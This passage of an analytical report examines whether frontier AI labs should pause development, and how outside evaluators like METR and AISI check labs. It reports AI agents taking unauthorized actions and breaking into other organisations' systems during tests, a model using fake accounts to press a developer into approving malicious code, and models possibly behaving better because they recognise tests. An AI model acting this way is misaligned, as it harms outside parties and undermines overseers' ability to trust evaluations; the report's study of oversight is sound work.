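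Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in pausing. It had said it wouldn't need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were working (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It paused some reinforcement learning after finding that its own AI agents had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during tests, Nolan (2026) reported on September 2 in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a lab is more likely to pause because of its own accidents than because a rival has paused.

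The labs then began to discuss slowing down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An endorsement commits the companies to little until they agree on how much to slow down and who will check that they do.

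On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model) and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend).

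Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But his delay is hard to reconcile with the view, which Axios found common among AI developers, that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic slowed down alone for six weeks and announced the delay eleven days after going public, when it had new shareholders to answer to. It also had $81 billion in new money, which made the delay easier to afford.

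In the first reaction from a rival, OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But OpenAI can support guardrails without delaying a model.

### The debate over stopping alone

Some people want a pause much longer than six weeks. In 2026, people who follow AI safety argued about whether Anthropic should stop improving its models even if no other lab did. One supporter proposed that the company stop for three months, put all its resources into safety research, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other labs to join.

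Supporters expect a pause to persuade people who have ignored warnings that involved less sacrifice. They point out that Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said roughly that they would stop if others did. They also cite the response to Mythos as proof that a lab can influence governments by giving something up. They think less careful labs couldn't catch up by much in three months. Some add that if making powerful AI safe is extremely hard, it matters little which lab fails first, so Anthropic would lose nothing important by giving up its lead.

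Opponents of a pause by Anthropic doubt that other labs would follow. They say the company can do this only once, and would rather it waited until researchers at more labs were worried. In the meantime it can gain customers, recruit talented people and deepen its relationships with officials. If it stopped and nobody followed, it would lose revenue, which also pays for its safety researchers' computing power.

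The two sides also disagree about why the Mythos decision worked. Opponents argue that it worked because Anthropic had a specific concern that outsiders could understand, whereas a pause over a general fear of losing control would look like arrogance or a bid for publicity. They cite OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid" but gave the public almost no evidence, and he was back within days. In their view, a lab that stops should publish what frightened it and show that other labs' models have the same problem.

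The opponents' point about evidence is persuasive. OpenAI's break-in was specific and easy to understand, and within eight weeks the leading labs had all endorsed a slower pace. Amodei's November delay gave rivals no comparable finding to act on. However, a lab may have good reason to stop before it can prove a danger, for instance if it no longer trusts its own tests. A rule that only a proven danger justifies a pause would keep that lab working when it understood its models least.

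The claim that Anthropic can pause only once is less convincing. Anthropic paused part of its training in the summer and delayed a model in November. OpenAI had launched a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, by September 11, weeks after it disclosed its own pause. Siddiqui reported that demand was so strong that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. So labs seem able to repeat short pauses without much harm to their position. The objection is much stronger against a halt with no end date, because customers and staff would have to decide whether to wait.

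The effect of a pause also depends on what the labs want. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. One lab's pause would then only help its rivals. But if Altman and Hassabis meant what they said, each lab would rather stop if the others did, and continues only because it doubts that they will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it one player's visible first step can persuade the others to follow. The pausing lab would have to let outsiders inspect it, since rivals who can't verify a pause have no reason to believe it.

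### How long a paused lab would stay current

A rough calculation can test the premise that a paused lab soon falls behind. Suppose a lab is level with its best rival when it pauses. It then trains no new models, does no research on better methods and learns nothing from others, while its rivals keep improving at their recent pace.

One measure of that pace is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months. After a pause of *t* months, rivals' models could handle tasks 2^(t/4) times as long as the paused lab's best model.

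A second measure is algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab that returned with its old methods after a pause of t months would need 6^(t/12) times as much computing power as its rivals to train an equally capable model.

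| Length of pause | Length of tasks rivals' models can do, compared with the paused lab's | Computing power the paused lab needs, compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 36 times |

Amodei's comparison of AI companies gives a rough idea of how soon a paused lab would fall behind. He wrote that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few" means four, a lab that paused while level with its US rivals would be unusually far behind them after four months, or after about six if it started two months ahead. Chinese labs would usually catch up with it within 6 to 12 months if they improved as fast as American ones.

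The size of the gap depends on how fast task length doubles. Before the recent acceleration, it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, after a year's pause, rivals' models could do tasks about 3.3 times as long as the paused lab's models could, rather than 8 times. If AI speeds up AI research further, the gap would grow faster than the table shows.

The assumption that the lab learns nothing is too harsh for most proposed pauses. A lab that stopped only its largest training runs could keep its researchers and keep looking for better methods. But it couldn't read about its rivals' best methods, because frontier labs keep those secret. Anthropic, for example, generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, so much of what a paused lab missed would be unpublished.

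By these figures, the three-month pause that some supporters want would leave Anthropic behind, but within the usual gap between labs. A year-long pause would put it well behind the frontier and move it towards the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. Anthropic is therefore right that a lab can't stop for long and expect to lead when it returns.

The lab's influence on rules need not decline at the same rate. After a year, its staff could still advise lawmakers on who should test models or what companies should disclose, but they would be less useful in setting thresholds for dangerous abilities. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. If Anthropic had stopped there, its rivals' models could have done tasks of about 96 hours, or 12 working days, a year later. Anthropic's staff would know those models only as customers. The company would also have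 no successor to Mythos to offer the officials who consulted it about cybersecurity.

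## Influence on AI safety from people who do not build frontier models

If Anthropic stopped training models, its staff would soon know the newest systems only from the outside, like most other people who work on AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that efforts to raise the industry's standards are "hugely more effective" when the company making them is at the frontier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If influence requires building frontier models, then a researcher who quits, an employee who resigns in protest and an organization that only tests models should all have very little of it.

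### Joseph Redmon gives up computer vision

Joseph Redmon was a graduate student at the University of Washington when he and his colleagues created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds objects in pictures. Earlier programs typically examined many parts of an image separately. YOLO passes the whole image through a neural network once to predict what each object is and where, so it is fast enough for live video. Its speed also makes it useful for surveillance cameras and military drones.

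Redmon had doubts well before he quit. According to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he wrote sarcastically in an earlier paper that the military, which helps fund this research, "has never done bad things." In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped working on computer vision because its military uses and threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore."

Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao continued the work, publishing YOLOv4 in April 2020, two months after Redmon's announcement. The encyclopedia entry *You Only Look Once* lists versions up to YOLOv12 by 2025, from various researchers with no official connection to the original team. Redmon had published his methods and code, so his successors didn't need his help or permission.

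For 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering ethics and possible consequences for society. Some accounts connect this rule with Joseph Redmon's exit from computer vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that he disclosed his decision in a Twitter discussion about the rule, which the organizers had already announced, so he can't have caused it. A group of computer scientists had proposed something similar in 2018. The separate statement lasted only one year, and in 2021 the organizers replaced it with a checklist that includes a question about harm to society.

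His exit doesn't seem to have changed the field's habits either. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) write that computer vision researchers still tend to present their work as neutral and purely technical, even as armies use more of it.

Redmon's case strongly supports the claim that others will take over abandoned work. It is weaker evidence about what a person can achieve by leaving, because he left alone and doesn't seem to have campaigned for any rule afterwards. He didn't respond to an interview request for *Code No Evil*, a news item about his decision. By contrast, the scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria did so as a group and then spent months briefing governments and funders.

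### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, and he had already shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and had worked there for ten years. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. News organizations around the world covered his warnings, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

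It is much harder to find a rule that Hinton changed. Britain set up the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute at about the time he left Google, but the government had announced the first £100 million for it a week before he left. At the end of May 2023, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The president of the European Commission quoted it in her annual speech. However, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed it, so its success doesn't show that someone outside the labs could have drawn the same attention alone.

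A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophic harm. Hinton publicly supported the bill. Anthropic asked for specific changes, and the bill's sponsor made many of them, such as removing the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. Anthropic's influence on the wording supports Amodei's view that a frontier company has more say over details, but several of Anthropic's changes weakened the bill.

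Hinton may have made it easier for politicians to take extreme AI risks seriously, but nobody can separate his effect from that of ChatGPT, which came out five months before he left Google.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

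Vox reported on the agreements that May. Within a week OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he hadn't known he would when he refused to sign.

This is a fairly clear case of influence because OpenAI apologized for a specific policy and changed it days after the public learned of it. Kokotajlo shares the credit with the reporter and other former employees, some of whom supplied documents. None of them needed to be building models at the time, though the former employees' influence did depend on having worked at OpenAI.

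In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. They wanted companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to create an anonymous way to report concerns. That September, William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee. California's SB 53, which became law a year later, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

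The law resembles the letter, but SB 1047 contained whistleblower protections before the letter came out. The former employees probably helped by giving legislators a recent example of a company that had silenced its staff. The resulting protections limit AI development only indirectly, by making it easier for regulators to learn when a company is taking risks.

Kokotajlo became much better known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might escape human control, which he wrote with several colleagues. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, but no federal rule has an obvious connection to it. The forecast seems to have had less demonstrable influence than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a contract.

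### How evaluators keep up

Evaluators are organizations that test AI models and judge their developers' claims about safety. METR, a nonprofit in California, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are two of the best known. Neither trains frontier models, yet Anthropic credits METR with the idea behind its original scaling policy. METR also developed the measure of task length that AI companies now use to describe their progress.

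Safety organizations that do not build frontier models stay current partly by hiring people from labs that do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Such recruits bring unwritten knowledge that lets them recognize misleading test results.

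Evaluators also run their own experiments. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described MirrorCode, a test it developed with the research group Epoch AI. An AI agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can now finish some of these tasks, which would take a person weeks. AISI tests models before their release and studies whether people can still monitor them, as it explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It also gave away its testing software, Inspect, which METR and others have adopted.

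These experiments can reveal things that a developer did not know or would rather not discuss. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI test, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they recognized that they were in a test. AISI could find the behavior by itself, but to settle the disagreement it would probably need to know a lot about how Anthropic trained the newer models.

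The remaining source of knowledge for people who do not build frontier models is access to companies' unreleased models and internal records. By June, METR had access to internal models at four companies, and one of its researchers was working inside Anthropic.

Access has become more important as models have improved. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and Anthropic supplied a little extra evidence for this. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had only ten business days to test the model. METR drafted the summary,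 which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and an internal critique and let METR interview staff. In May of the following year, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not given adequate evidence that its models posed little risk of automating AI research, but METR agreed with that conclusion on the basis of other evidence. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

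METR published its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20, 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

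Unlike the public, the reviewers could read Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful expert who had read only the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much.

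The review was fairly limited. The reviewers saw nothing confidential apart from the internal report, so they depended on what Anthropic's staff had chosen to write down. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove any part of the text. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

METR got much more access for two documents it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But after seeing extensive internal data, it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

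In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because publishing a lab's best methods could make the race more dangerous. METR could still state its overall conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

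The October review rested on less evidence, but Anthropic redacted none of the text. In November METR had far more evidence but could show readers less of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that scientists outside the companies struggle to contribute to discussions about safety standards because they know so much less than the companies do. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, those scientists remain uninformed, and nobody can easily tell whether the evaluator did a good job.

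### Access that a lab can take away

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a piece of information belongs in one of them.

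Anthropic has compared these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't send its examiner away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, connections that would require an accountant to decline an audit.

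Gyges is right about authority. If METR's criticism became too damaging, Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement, and METR must know this when deciding how harshly to write. The social ties are a downside of the hiring that keeps METR competent, since people who understand frontier labs have usually worked in one or know people who work there.

But METR can still have an effect. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The prospect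 of an outside review led Anthropic's staff to discover the mistake before METR had examined the missing transcripts.

A law could make it harder for AI companies to refuse evaluators access to their models. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, appoint independent experts to carry it out, and fine a company that refuses. AISI began without any comparable power and has relied on companies' agreement. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including how to fund them and keep them independent. If governments adopt its ideas, Anthropic, a frontier lab, will have helped write the rules for the evaluators who inspect it.

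Anyone with enough skill can test a model that is already on sale, design a better measure of its abilities, or find a gap in a company's published reasoning. Outsiders can also propose rules for the labs, as METR did with scaling policies. But they need a lab's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it, to test a model before its release, check whether internal monitoring works, or find out how much AI is speeding up the lab's research. These last three tasks matter most for deciding when a lab should slow down.

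### What former insiders still know

An engineer who leaves a frontier lab immediately loses access to its newest models and methods, and what the engineer remembers soon becomes outdated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that the frontier changes as much in three months as everything else does in three years. He was explaining why researchers avoid slow academic journals, but the same pace makes technical knowledge go out of date quickly. A former AI researcher may remember everything about a system that the lab no longer uses, unlike the workers at Lockheed's aircraft plant, who forgot skills that were still useful.

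Knowledge of how a company treats its staff or makes decisions also fades, but probably more slowly. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there but this would probably be somewhat different now. Kokotajlo's knowledge of the exit agreements was valuable because he used it within weeks of leaving, while OpenAI was still asking people to sign them. Hinton's authority has lasted better because it comes from decades of published science and hardly depends on what he knew about Google's products in 2023.

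METR and AISI can replace what their recruits forget by testing new models and hiring people who have left a lab more recently. If the labs cut off their access, both could still test released models, but their knowledge would fall behind by roughly the time between a model's first use inside a lab and its release, which is probably a few months for most models. Labs can also restrict their most dangerous models to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and an evaluator without access might never test those.
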